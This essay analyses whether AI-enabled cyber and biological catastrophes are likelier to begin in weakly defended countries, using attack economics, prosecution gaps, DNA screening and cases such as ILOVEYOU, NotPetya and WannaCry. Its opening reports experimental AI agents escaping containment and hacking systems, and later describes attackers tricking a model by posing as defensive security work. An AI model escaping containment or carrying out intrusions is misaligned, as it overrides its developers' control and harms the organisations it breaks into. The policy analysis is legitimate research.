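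The argument about weak countries starts from AI proliferation, but this incident did not require any proliferation. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule about which models can be released to the public would not have covered it. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly complain that regulators concentrate on the terms of release and pay too little attention to how developers deploy and contain their models.

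The lapse was not the only one, if California's attorney general is right. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control that often during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

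Still, the intrusion was far from a catastrophe. Hugging Face's security team noticed and stopped it, and OpenAI has found nothing else as severe. If the same agents had entered a provincial hospital's unmonitored network, they might have stayed much longer. That case would not fit either view neatly, because the trouble would have started in a rich country and become worse in a weak one.

### Attempts and failures

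The two sides can agree that attacks on weak countries succeed more often and still disagree about where a catastrophe is more likely to start, because that depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds.

Suppose there are 10,000 serious attempts a year to start a disaster, of which only 1% take place in weakly defended countries. Defences there fail 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% in well-defended countries, so weak countries fail 100 times as often per attempt. The numbers of successful attempts are

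- weak countries: 100 × 0.10 = 10
- strong countries: 9,900 × 0.001 = 9.9

The two groups contribute almost equally. On these invented figures, each weak country in the earlier 190-country example would be only about four times as likely as a strong one to let a disaster start in a given year, not 100 times. The same calculation applies to accidents if an "attempt" means a year of work in a laboratory or a test of a dangerous AI model.

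Small changes in either number matter a great deal. The table gives the share of successful attempts that take place in weak countries.

| Share of attempts in weak countries | Weak countries fail 10 times as often | Weak countries fail 100 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

A successful attempt also has to spread before it endangers the world. Suppose weak and strong countries have equal numbers of successful attempts. If harm is ten times as likely to spread from a strong country, because more of the world depends on its software, weak countries start only about 9% of the disasters that go global. If harm is ten times as likely to spread from a weak country, because nobody there notices an outbreak in time, they start about 91%. Someone could therefore consistently believe that a global cyber disaster is likelier to start in a strong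 country and a pandemic in a weak one. The view that harm mostly stays where it lands amounts to claiming that very little spreads from weak countries.

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- **Where do attackers strike?** Weak countries are easier to attack, but rich ones have more worth stealing, and trailing-edge organisations in rich countries may offer attackers both advantages.
- **Where do attackers work from?** Counting attacks by victim would miss a country that shelters attackers but suffers few attacks itself.
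- **What spreads?** A virus, a flaw in widely used software and a locked hospital database differ greatly in how easily they cause harm in another country.
- **Can anyone measure weakness?** The 100-fold difference in the example is invented. Without a reliable measure, donors cannot tell which countries most need help, or whether their help has worked.
- **Can other countries cover for a weak one?** A vaccine or a software fix made abroad may stop the harm, provided it arrives in time and the weak country can use it.

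## Do attackers strike where defences are weakest?

Most computer criminals want money, so victims with little of it are hardly worth their time. Many badly defended organisations have escaped attack for this reason alone. The third premise of the argument about weak countries, that attacks occur where defences are weak, is therefore true only if attackers have a reason to choose easy victims.

### Why attackers ignored many easy victims

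Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, start from a simple rule: a criminal attacks only if he expects to gain more than he spends. They add that fear of punishment deters some attacks that would otherwise pay. In symbols, suppose an attack costs C, succeeds with probability p and then yields G. With probability q it leads to a punishment that the attacker would pay F to avoid. He goes ahead if

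pG > C + qF.

Weak defences raise p, but a poor victim has a low G. The risk of punishment, q, depends largely on where the attacker lives.

Until recently C consisted mostly of skilled people's time. Someone had to choose each target, break in, and navigate an unfamiliar network. Murphy and Stone cite an estimate that a specialist took about three weeks on average to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Many people with the right skills preferred well-paid software jobs. Attackers therefore had more weaknesses available than they could use and could be selective. Murphy and Stone also cite a 2012 study by Herley, who concluded that attackers rationally pick victims where a successful break-in is very likely to make money. A clinic with no password on its patient records may be easy to break into but unable to pay a ransom.

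This could explain why trailing-edge organisations, a term Murphy and Stone coined, spend so little on security. They quote a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. The first figure may exaggerate the problem, since a small firm without a written policy may have computers that update themselves. Murphy and Stone think it plausible that managers expect an attack to do little damage, or expect not to be attacked at all, which has been roughly right for most firms.

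### What changes when attacks get cheaper

The table shows how a fall in cost could change this. All the numbers are invented, and it leaves out punishment.

| Victim | Chance of success | Ransom | Expected gain | Profit if an attack costs $5,000 | Profit if it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, rich country | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $9,800 |
| Provincial hospital, poor country | 40% | $5,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 | $1,800 |
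| Village clinic, poor country | 80% | $100 | $80 | −$4,920 | −$120 |

When an attack costs $5,000, only the company is worth attacking, although it has by far the best defences. At $200, the hospital is worth attacking too, but the clinic still isn't, even though it is the easiest victim. The company remains more profitable to attack than the hospital, so a gang that can manage only a few attacks will keep choosing the company. The hospital is in danger only if the gang can attack both.

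Murphy and Stone give three reasons to expect attacks to become easier and less risky for attackers. An AI system can run much of an attack without supervision, so one criminal can attack many victims. People with no training can carry out attacks because the system supplies the knowledge. Investigators also lose some of their best clues, such as reused code and the hours at which an attacker works, which lowers q.

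AI also makes obscurity less of a protection. Software can already scan most of the internet's addresses in minutes, and an AI system could then check which of the machines found have an exploitable flaw. AI reduces the time needed to exploit these flaws too. Either Murphy or Stone produced working attacks within hours using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, together with published descriptions of several serious flaws and the affected software's change history.

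The computing needed for an attack already costs little. Woodward and Rogoyski report an NCSC estimate from March 2026 of about £65 for a full attempt on a simulated company network, though no public model completed that attack at the time. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra achieved a complete break-in for $168. Neither figure includes the cost of choosing a victim and collecting the ransom.

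Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its assessment agrees with Murphy and Stone's. AI lowers attackers' costs and leaves the potential payoffs largely unchanged, which makes "previously marginal targets viable". In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI systems to do the work, and no longer in technical skill.

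The most obvious objection to this forecast is that AI helps defenders too. It can write fixes, review new code, keep track of an organisation's machines and detect intruders. Murphy and Stone accept this, and even expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders. But they reply that software makers already write most fixes quickly, and that the delay is in getting customers to install them.

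One example is Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. In March 2017 the government warned it about a serious flaw, and staff patched the systems they knew about but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed 76 days later. An AI inventory of the company's machines might have found the forgotten application, but an audit had recommended a proper inventory years earlier and Equifax had not acted on it.

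A second objection is that attackers hold back for fear of provoking governments, and would keep doing so. Murphy and Stone doubt it, because restraint is harder to coordinate among many attackers, and because attackers can't predict the damage they will do. The gang behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause shortages.

Some organisations might also reasonably decide that an occasional breach costs less than better security. Murphy and Stone answer that security staff would be scarce after a wave of attacks and that repairs could take years. Much of the damage falls on customers and the public, so governments have reason to act even if the organisation is right about its own costs.

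Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that making software flaws easier to find need not make attackers much more capable, because they already have other easy ways in. In the breaches that the American telecoms company Verizon analysed for its 2025 report, attackers got in through a software flaw in 20% of cases, stolen login details in 22% and fraudulent email in 16%. This weakens the part of Murphy and Stone's case that depends on new flaws. It weakens the part about labour less, since AI makes the other routes easier too. For example, one criminal in Anthropic's report ran an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

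### Where the recorded attacks went

The Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of 2025, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, is an early test of what attackers do when AI reduces the human labour an attack needs. Its operators tricked Anthropic's model by presenting the attack as defensive security work, and left it to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical steps, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They did not use the labour they saved to look for easy victims, and most of the roughly 30 organisations they targeted kept them out. But spies want particular secrets, so we can infer little from their choices about what a criminal gang would do.

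Most of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report were also aimed at valuable victims. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. Criminals broke into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. Another attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in four days.

The clearest African exception is a government technology authority in North Africa, which the same Russian group broke into with stolen login details. The group took over the authority's central account server and copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic does not say why the group chose the authority. The theft suggests that a government can become worth attacking by putting its records online, whether or not the country is rich. About 45 African governments now run digital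 services, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026).

The report's other African cases are political. A Russian operative used Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic, and a French advertising company ran fake news sites aimed partly at the Democratic Republic of Congo. In Kenya, someone prepared fake grassroots posts for the 2027 election. The Institute for Security Studies adds that Claude was used to profile opposition figures in Mali. None of these attackers picked a country for its poorly protected computers.

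Anthropic warns that it selected notable cases rather than typical ones. It also sees only people who use its own models. A gang that used a downloaded open-weight model to rob provincial hospitals would not appear in the report.

INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) covers more ordinary kinds of crime, and one of its figures seems to count heavily against the third premise. South Africa, one of the continent's richer and better-connected countries, accounted for 92% of ransomware detections in Africa in 2025. Cabo Verde came second with 4%. The press article *AI puts Africa on the cybersecurity front line* (Gibson, 2026) misreports the 92% as the figure for "Southern Africa". It also cites 70% of detections of business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a manager or supplier, as further evidence that the area is heavily targeted. INTERPOL attributes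 both figures to South Africa alone, and the second is the share of detections that *originated* there.

The 92% is a share of the attacks detected by one security company, TrendAI, so it doesn't show that criminals prefer richer targets. A company can detect attacks only on systems it monitors. Suppose two countries suffer 1,000 attacks each, and the company monitors 23% of the machines in one and 2% in the other. It will record 230 attacks in the first and 20 in the second, and the first will appear to have suffered 92% of the total.

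The blogger onyxdigital makes this criticism in *South Africa is the flashlight* and points out oddities in the figures. If Cabo Verde's 16,997 detections are 4% of the total, South Africa must have had roughly 391,000. The previous year's edition gave South Africa 17,849, according to The Citizen's *Interpol warns of Africa cybercrime surge, SA also affected*. The twentyfold increase seems more likely to reflect a change in what the company counts or monitors than a rise in attacks. Egypt, second in the earlier edition with 12,281 detections, is missing from the new ranking. The same number would now be about 3% of the total, more than Nigeria's share, so either Egypt's detections fell sharply or INTERPOL left them out.

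onyxdigital also points out that South Africa is one of the few African countries that require organisations to disclose breaches within 72 hours. That can't explain the 92%, because a disclosure law has no effect on a security company's sensors. It does affect crime reports. In INTERPOL's survey of 36 countries, 89% of respondents called underreporting a pervasive problem, and INTERPOL thinks this is probably why Central Africa appears to have so little ransomware.

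Another measurement in the report helps a little because it does not depend on who buys security products. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet from outside, found 43.6% of Africa's exposed vulnerabilities in South Africa. A well-connected country has more machines, and therefore more badly protected ones. Criminals who looked only for weak machines could still end up in South Africa more often than anywhere else in Africa.

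The second measurement is of botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Angola had 38% of the botnet detections by another security company, Fortinet, while Cameroon had 24% and South Africa 9%. Hijacking one more computer costs almost nothing, and its owner doesn't have to be able to pay a ransom, so attack economics predicts that such attacks will reach poor victims. But Fortinet's detections also depend on what it monitors, so the contrast with the ransomware figures is only suggestive.

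The reported losses also fit Murphy and Stone's forecast. Between 2024 and 2025, losses to cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million, and identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss per victim stayed at about $5,500. Criminals seem to have reached more people, but not richer ones, although better reporting would produce the same pattern.

INTERPOL attributes the increase mainly to AI-assisted fraud, but the evidence for AI's role is thin. INTERPOL's widely repeated figure that 55% of cybercrime in Africa involves AI comes from a survey of investigators, and onyxdigital notes that 47 of those 55 percentage points are for AI being used "occasionally". Only 8% of the agencies' intelligence analysts have advanced AI expertise, so many may not recognise AI use.

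### Attackers who want something other than money

An attacker trying to coerce a government gains more from a victim that can't cope without the systems he has disabled. Poor defences and slow recovery therefore make a country a more attractive target, as they may have done in the ransomware attacks on Costa Rica's government in 2022. In August 2025 ransomware stopped Nigeria's customs service from clearing cargo at the main ports, and importers ran up an estimated $18 million in storage fees. INTERPOL describes ransomware of this kind as economic coercion, but the disruption doesn't prove that motive, because a gang that only wants money also has reason to attack services that can't stay closed. Coercion can also fail against a poor country. Uganda's electricity transmission company restored service from backups after a suspected ransomware attack the same month.

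Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible does not want a ransom and may not fear punishment. If he plans to release a pathogen, he cares how far it will spread. In a country with weak disease surveillance, the infection would have more time before anyone noticed, but at a busy airport in a rich country, more travellers would carry it. He might also act near home, where he has a laboratory and knows the area. He is the attacker most likely to cause a global catastrophe on purpose, but figures on ransomware and fraud are almost no guide to what he would do.

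### Countries and organisations

A criminal who scans the internet for unpatched servers may not care which country they are in. Equifax, in the United States, lost its records because it had forgotten an old application. The national telecoms provider of Namibia, a much poorer country, made a similar mistake. It lost about 500,000 records in December 2024 because, INTERPOL says, it had left an administrative portal open to the public internet.

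The country still affects how much victims can pay and how quickly they recover, and a spy or an attacker whose aim is coercion may choose the country first. For profit-driven crime, though, the third premise is closer to the truth if it refers to organisations that have both weak defences and something worth stealing. Many of these are in countries with good laws and capable regulators. INTERPOL considers Southern Africa's regulation the most mature on the continent, but a gang looking for exposed machines will still find far more in South Africa than in Burundi, which has 0.3% of the vulnerabilities that Shadowserver detected.

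## Do attackers work from countries that cannot regulate or prosecute them?

When a gang hacks a hospital abroad, the police who investigate can't arrest anyone without help from the authorities where the gang lives. If that country has no law against what the gang did, or no one to enforce the law, the chance of punishment (q in the rule for when an attack is worthwhile) is close to zero, and the gang can try again.

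### The worm that no Philippine law covered

On May 4, 2000, emails with the subject line ILOVEYOU began to spread from the Philippines. Each carried an attachment that looked like a love letter. When someone opened it on a Windows computer, it overwrote picture and music files, tried to install a program that stole passwords, and used Microsoft Outlook to email itself to everyone in the victim's address books, so the next recipients got it from someone they knew.

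The worm spread westwards with the working day, from Asia to Europe and the United States. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), testimony to the US Senate from Congress's auditors, reports that by six that evening an American reporting centre had heard from over 400 sources about infections involving more than 420,000 internet hosts. The worm disrupted the International Monetary Fund, the British Parliament and Belgium's banks. The auditors contacted 20 American government agencies and found that 13 had widespread infections.

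Nobody knows what the worm cost. Early estimates ran from $100 million to over $10 billion, and Brock declined to endorse any of them because lost working time is hard to price and companies conceal their losses. People usually repeat the higher figure. According to Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* (2000), the worm went to about 84 million users and affected 2.5 to 3 million. A cost of $10 billion would be over $3,000 per affected user, which seems high for a worm that most of the American agencies dealt with in a day or less.

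Internet providers traced the Love Bug worm to a telephone line in the apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former student whose computer college had rejected his thesis proposal for a password-stealing program. Agents raided the apartment four days after the outbreak began (CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*). But the Philippines had no law against computer crime, so investigators chose a 1998 act on the fraudulent use of credit cards, account numbers and passwords. A senior lawyer at the Department of Justice then advised that the act did not apply, because it did not mention hacking and because a hacker intends to destroy files, not to defraud anyone (Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*). Investigators still charged de Guzman under the act, and also with theft, but prosecutors dropped all the charges in August.

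The victims' countries had laws against hacking, but a state usually extradites a suspect only if the act is also a crime under its own law. The gap in Philippine law therefore protected de Guzman from American courts as well.

A new law closed the gap within six weeks. *Republic Act No. 8792* (Official Gazette, 2000) punishes hacking and the introduction of viruses with six months to three years in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 pesos. It could not apply to what de Guzman had done before it became law.

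Even if the law had existed earlier, prosecutors might not have convicted the Love Bug suspect. Investigators found 17 diskettes but no computer in the raid, and prosecutors also dismissed the theft charge for lack of evidence. The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001) reported that investigators were still trying to hold him accountable a year after the outbreak. He did not admit writing the worm until about two decades later, when a journalist found him at a phone repair stall.

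ILOVEYOU is good evidence that someone in a country without the right laws can do damage around the world and go unpunished, but it is much weaker evidence that attackers seek out such countries, because de Guzman already lived in the Philippines and did not move there for its criminal code.

### States that could prosecute but don't

The chance of punishment depends on several things going right in turn. Investigators have to identify the attacker (with probability i), the law has to cover what he did (l), the evidence has to be good enough for a court (e), and the state has to be willing to prosecute (w). If each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, then

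q = i × l × e × w.

If any one factor is near zero, the attacker is safe, even if the others improve. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Country | i | l | e | w | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computer-crime law, inexperienced police | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0% |
| The same country after passing a law | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 22% |
| Capable state that shelters attackers | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7% |
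| The same state with perfect evidence | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8% |

The Philippines in 2000 resembles the first row. Russia, where many of the best-known ransomware gangs have worked, resembles the third. Its criminal code has covered hacking since the 1990s and its security services are highly capable, but its constitution forbids the extradition of citizens, and the authorities have mostly left alone gangs that attack only foreigners. The gangs seem to avoid Russian victims for this reason. Some ransomware checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if they include Russian.

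Russia showed in January 2022 that it could act against cybercriminals when it wanted to. Its security service, the FSB, detained 14 alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States, and an American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and cooperation soon broke down. Governments can also do more than tolerate attackers. In 2019 the US Treasury accused the leader of Evil Corp, another Russian cybercrime group, of working for the FSB. North Korea's government runs hacking operations itself.

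Incapacity and unwillingness to prosecute need different remedies. A donor can pay for legal drafting and police training in a country like the Philippines of 2000, but the same help would achieve nothing in a state that protects its hackers. Other governments then have to rely on sanctions, seizing the hackers' money, or arresting them when they travel. Both problems reduce q, but only incapacity fits the argument about weakly defended countries, because a state that protects hackers can be strong, and the best-known shelter for ransomware gangs is a major military power.

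The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) cites INTERPOL's finding that Southeast Asia has become an epicentre for organised scam syndicates. Many of these syndicates run large guarded compounds, some in border areas where the government has little control and others under the protection of local officials or militias. A stronger police force would help against the compounds in border areas, but where officials or militias protect the compounds, it could end up working for them.

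### What the UN convention would change

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is meant to close such gaps everywhere. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. By November 6, 2026, it had 95 signatures but only three ratifications, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). After the Hanoi ceremony, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime had expected that reaching 40 would not take long.

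If the convention takes effect, its members will have to criminalize hacking, malware attacks and several kinds of online fraud and abuse. That would raise l and remove the obstacle to extradition that protected de Guzman. Other provisions would raise e. A private company in another country often holds the evidence, and obtaining it can take months or years, which gives a syndicate time to destroy its servers and move. Under the convention, a state could ask another to preserve data immediately while the formal request is processed, and each member would keep a contact on duty around the clock. A chapter on technical assistance deals with countries that lack the investigators to use these provisions.

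The convention would do less about countries that are unwilling to act. Russia, which began the push for a UN treaty, signed it, as did China and North Korea, but none of them had ratified it as of July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The three states that have ratified it, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all opted out of the clause that lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice. Azerbaijan also limited one of the basic offences to acts that cause serious harm. The United States did not sign in Hanoi and told The Record that it was still reviewing the treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database had not recorded a US signature by late September 2026.

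Human rights groups object that repressive governments could use the treaty's cooperation powers to pursue critics abroad. The treaty calls for oversight and legal remedies, but a democracy that doubts another member's courts may still be slow to hand over evidence, and this distrust may be greatest between the members whose cooperation would be most valuable.

The Budapest Convention, in force since 2004, already requires each member to put a list of crimes into its own law, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), and those that joined in the previous few years include Sierra Leone, Benin, Kiribati and São Tomé and Príncipe. Countries with no computer-crime law are therefore probably much rarer than in 2000.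 Countries that have such a law but hardly anyone trained to enforce it are a more realistic worry.

### Checks on orders for synthetic DNA

A computer criminal can work with a laptop and an internet connection. Someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs biological materials and somewhere to handle them, so regulators have more chances to stop him before anyone is hurt. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Qi Haotian, a Chinese scholar replying to Chan, thinks that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, cross-border access to materials, and practical know-how that circulates online. On that view, a weakly regulated country could give an attacker the materials and laboratory that an AI model cannot provide.

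One of the main controls on materials is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers in medicine, agriculture and basic science routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a genuine organisation with a legitimate use for the DNA. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order, and the company can refuse to fill it.

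Much of this began voluntarily. Several large manufacturers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on common screening rules. Governments have been slow to make them compulsory:

- **United States:** A 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. It was a condition of funding, not a law for every seller. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.
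- **United Kingdom:** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, which companies could choose whether to follow.
- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed legal duties for sellers in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that still needed the approval of the European Parliament and member governments.

At the start of 2026, none of the three had a law in force that required every seller to screen, so rich countries can have regulatory gaps too.

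A country without a DNA screening law undermines other countries' rules more if it exports DNA than if it only imports it. If it has no DNA manufacturers, its laboratories buy from abroad, and a foreign company that screens will check their orders. The missing law then does little harm, although the company may find it harder to verify a customer where there are few official records of who runs a laboratory. Manufacturers that export without screening affect every country they sell to. They also save the cost of the checks, which puts careful competitors at a disadvantage.

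Screening is therefore close to a weakest-link good among sellers, but not among countries in general, because most sellers are in places with a biotechnology industry and few of the world's weakest states have one. Importing countries can also partly protect themselves by requiring their laboratories to buy only from companies that screen, though this works best on laboratories that the authorities already know about.

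### What a base needs besides lax law

Cybercrime does not seem to be concentrated in the poorest and least governed countries, which suggests that lax law alone is not enough for it to flourish. In INTERPOL's figures for Africa, most of the business email compromise detected came from South Africa, which is comparatively well regulated. Detection is patchy, but the pattern is plausible. Fraudsters need reliable electricity, fast internet, people who can write convincingly to a foreign company, and a way to move the money they steal, and countries that have these also tend to have more police.

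The requirements are harder to meet in biology. Before 2001, the Taliban controlled most of Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda, giving it about as permissive a base as a terrorist group could want. According to the 9/11 Commission, a Malaysian member with a degree in biochemistry spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. The work did not lead to an attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories in a rich country, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. These are only two cases, but they suggest that both groups were free enough from interference and failed for other reasons.

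AI could change this if it supplied the missing skill. Chan writes that AI tools can help unsophisticated groups develop biological weapons "at an expert level". Models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but those tests don't measure the ability to carry out a procedure.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public experiment on that difference. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short. This one randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks resembling steps in virus research, using either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

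About four of the participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of those without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had a small negative effect or a large positive one. The estimate is weaker evidence than one from a planned analysis, because they chose to pool the results after seeing the data. If AI did multiply success by 1.4 at each of three consecutive, independent steps, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely, but the completion figures show no sign of such an increase.

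The trial's results do not rule out a smaller benefit, because so few people finished. A rough calculation from the two completion rates gives a 95% range from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. A six-point gain would have nearly doubled the completion rate, and the trial could still have failed to detect it.

Other limits matter more for the question of bases:

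- The models date from the middle of 2025. Better ones have appeared since, and the result cannot settle what those would do.
- The participants were novices. Someone with a biology degree and little practical experience might get more out of an AI model, because he would ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes.
- The researchers provided the laboratory. The trial tested whether AI could replace some of a person's training, not whether he could obtain equipment and materials in a country where both are scarce.

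The evidence is mildly reassuring about weakly regulated countries. Mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers, even when the novices had a working laboratory. A country short of both trained people and laboratories would therefore have been a poor base for biological work with AI of that generation, even if its government regulated very little. It would be a mistake to count on this for long, because AI may remove the shortage of skill before the other obstacles, and a country could then acquire laboratories faster than inspectors to oversee them.

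### What local rules can still control

A law against running a dangerous model is hard to enforce once the developer has published its parameters. Open-weight models reach the cyber capabilities of closed ones within months, and a person can run a published model in any country with suitable computers, or rent the computers from another country. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found that the model size needed to reach a given score on standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He estimated that ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough to run disinformation, phishing or voice-cloning campaigns like those seen in the past. Restricting access to computing power enough to prevent this would also block ordinary work such as protein research.

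Puri's calculation covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of that size could carry out all these campaigns. Kimi K3 has nearly a hundred times as many parameters, so using it requires owning powerful hardware or renting it from a company. A government can regulate cloud companies on its territory, but if it has none, there is hardly anyone for it to regulate.

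A government with few resources would therefore get more from watching people, materials and laboratories than from trying to keep out the models. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, already obliges every state to outlaw the making of biological weapons by private groups and to control related materials. Unlike the cybercrime convention, it needed no ratifications. Enforcement is difficult because a small laboratory looks much like any other building from outside. Michael O'Hanlon, writing in the same collection as Chan, notes that this makes biology harder to police than nuclear technology. But a poor country usually has few advanced laboratories, so a handful of trained inspectors could visit all of them.

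## When a cyberattack spreads from a weakly defended country, and when it stays there

The ILOVEYOU worm spread across borders by itself, but when a gang breaks into a ministry by hand and locks its files, the harm reaches other countries only if something carries it there.

Self-copying code spreads an attack across borders most directly, because each infected machine attacks others without anyone directing it. Shared software spreads an attack when thousands of organisations run a program with the same flaw or receive the same corrupted update. A company's internal network can carry an attack from a foreign branch office to headquarters. A bank may also send money abroad because a thief's payment order arrived over a system it trusts.

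### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked Ukraine through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to send tax information to the government. According to the national security website Lawfare, some computers that tried to update the program were redirected to a server that the hackers controlled. Installing updates promptly is normally good security, but here it let the attackers in.

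The malware, called NotPetya, then spread by itself using two tools. EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and an anonymous group had leaked that April, exploited a flaw in Windows. Mimikatz found administrators' passwords in a computer's memory. Microsoft had already fixed the Windows flaw, but NotPetya could enter one computer that lacked the fix, take a password from it and log in to computers that had the fix. It displayed a ransom demand, although the hackers had no means of restoring the files. They aimed to paralyse Ukraine's banks, companies and government.

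Foreign companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries also had M.E.Doc on their networks, because the government required businesses to use it. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. Together they reported losses of about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost the most, $670 million. The shipping company Maersk handled most of its usual volume by hand during the ten days it took to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. WPP, a British advertising group, lost only $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. FedEx had smaller assets than WPP but lost $400 million.

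The customers of these companies lost more than the companies did. Crosignani and colleagues estimated the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, which they call conservative, and found them concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. They found no significant losses among the customers' own customers or among the suppliers of the companies that NotPetya hit, so the economic damage mostly stopped one step down the supply chain. Their figures leave out Ukrainian companies, governments and hospitals. Estimates of the worldwide cost go as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*.

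Some of the harm was medical. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) says that Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. Heritage Valley later sued Nuance, a dictation software supplier and one of the eight companies, alleging that the malware had come in over a network connection between them. If so, an attack on Ukrainian taxpayers reached American patients through that supplier.

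NotPetya is the best evidence that a weakly defended country can be an entry point. *The Impact of Corruption on Cybersecurity*, by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, cites an estimate that before 2014 about 80% of the network software in Ukrainian enterprises was unlicensed or no longer supported. DFRLab blames NotPetya's success on the resulting lack of updates. The lack of updates may explain much of the damage inside Ukraine, but not how the attack got in, because it arrived with a software update.

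A better-defended country might not have been safe either. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers used the code to spy on a small number of those customers. If they had wanted to destroy data instead, an attack like NotPetya would have started in the United States.

### WannaCry

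On May 12, 2017, about six weeks before NotPetya, a worm called WannaCry used the same leaked NSA tool to lock computers and demand a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, prosecutors accuse a North Korean government hacking team of making WannaCry, but no court has tested the accusation.

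WannaCry searched the whole internet for vulnerable machines, so it didn't need a weakly defended country as an entry point. It found many in England's National Health Service (NHS), although nobody had targeted the NHS. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and locked 34 of them out of devices. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

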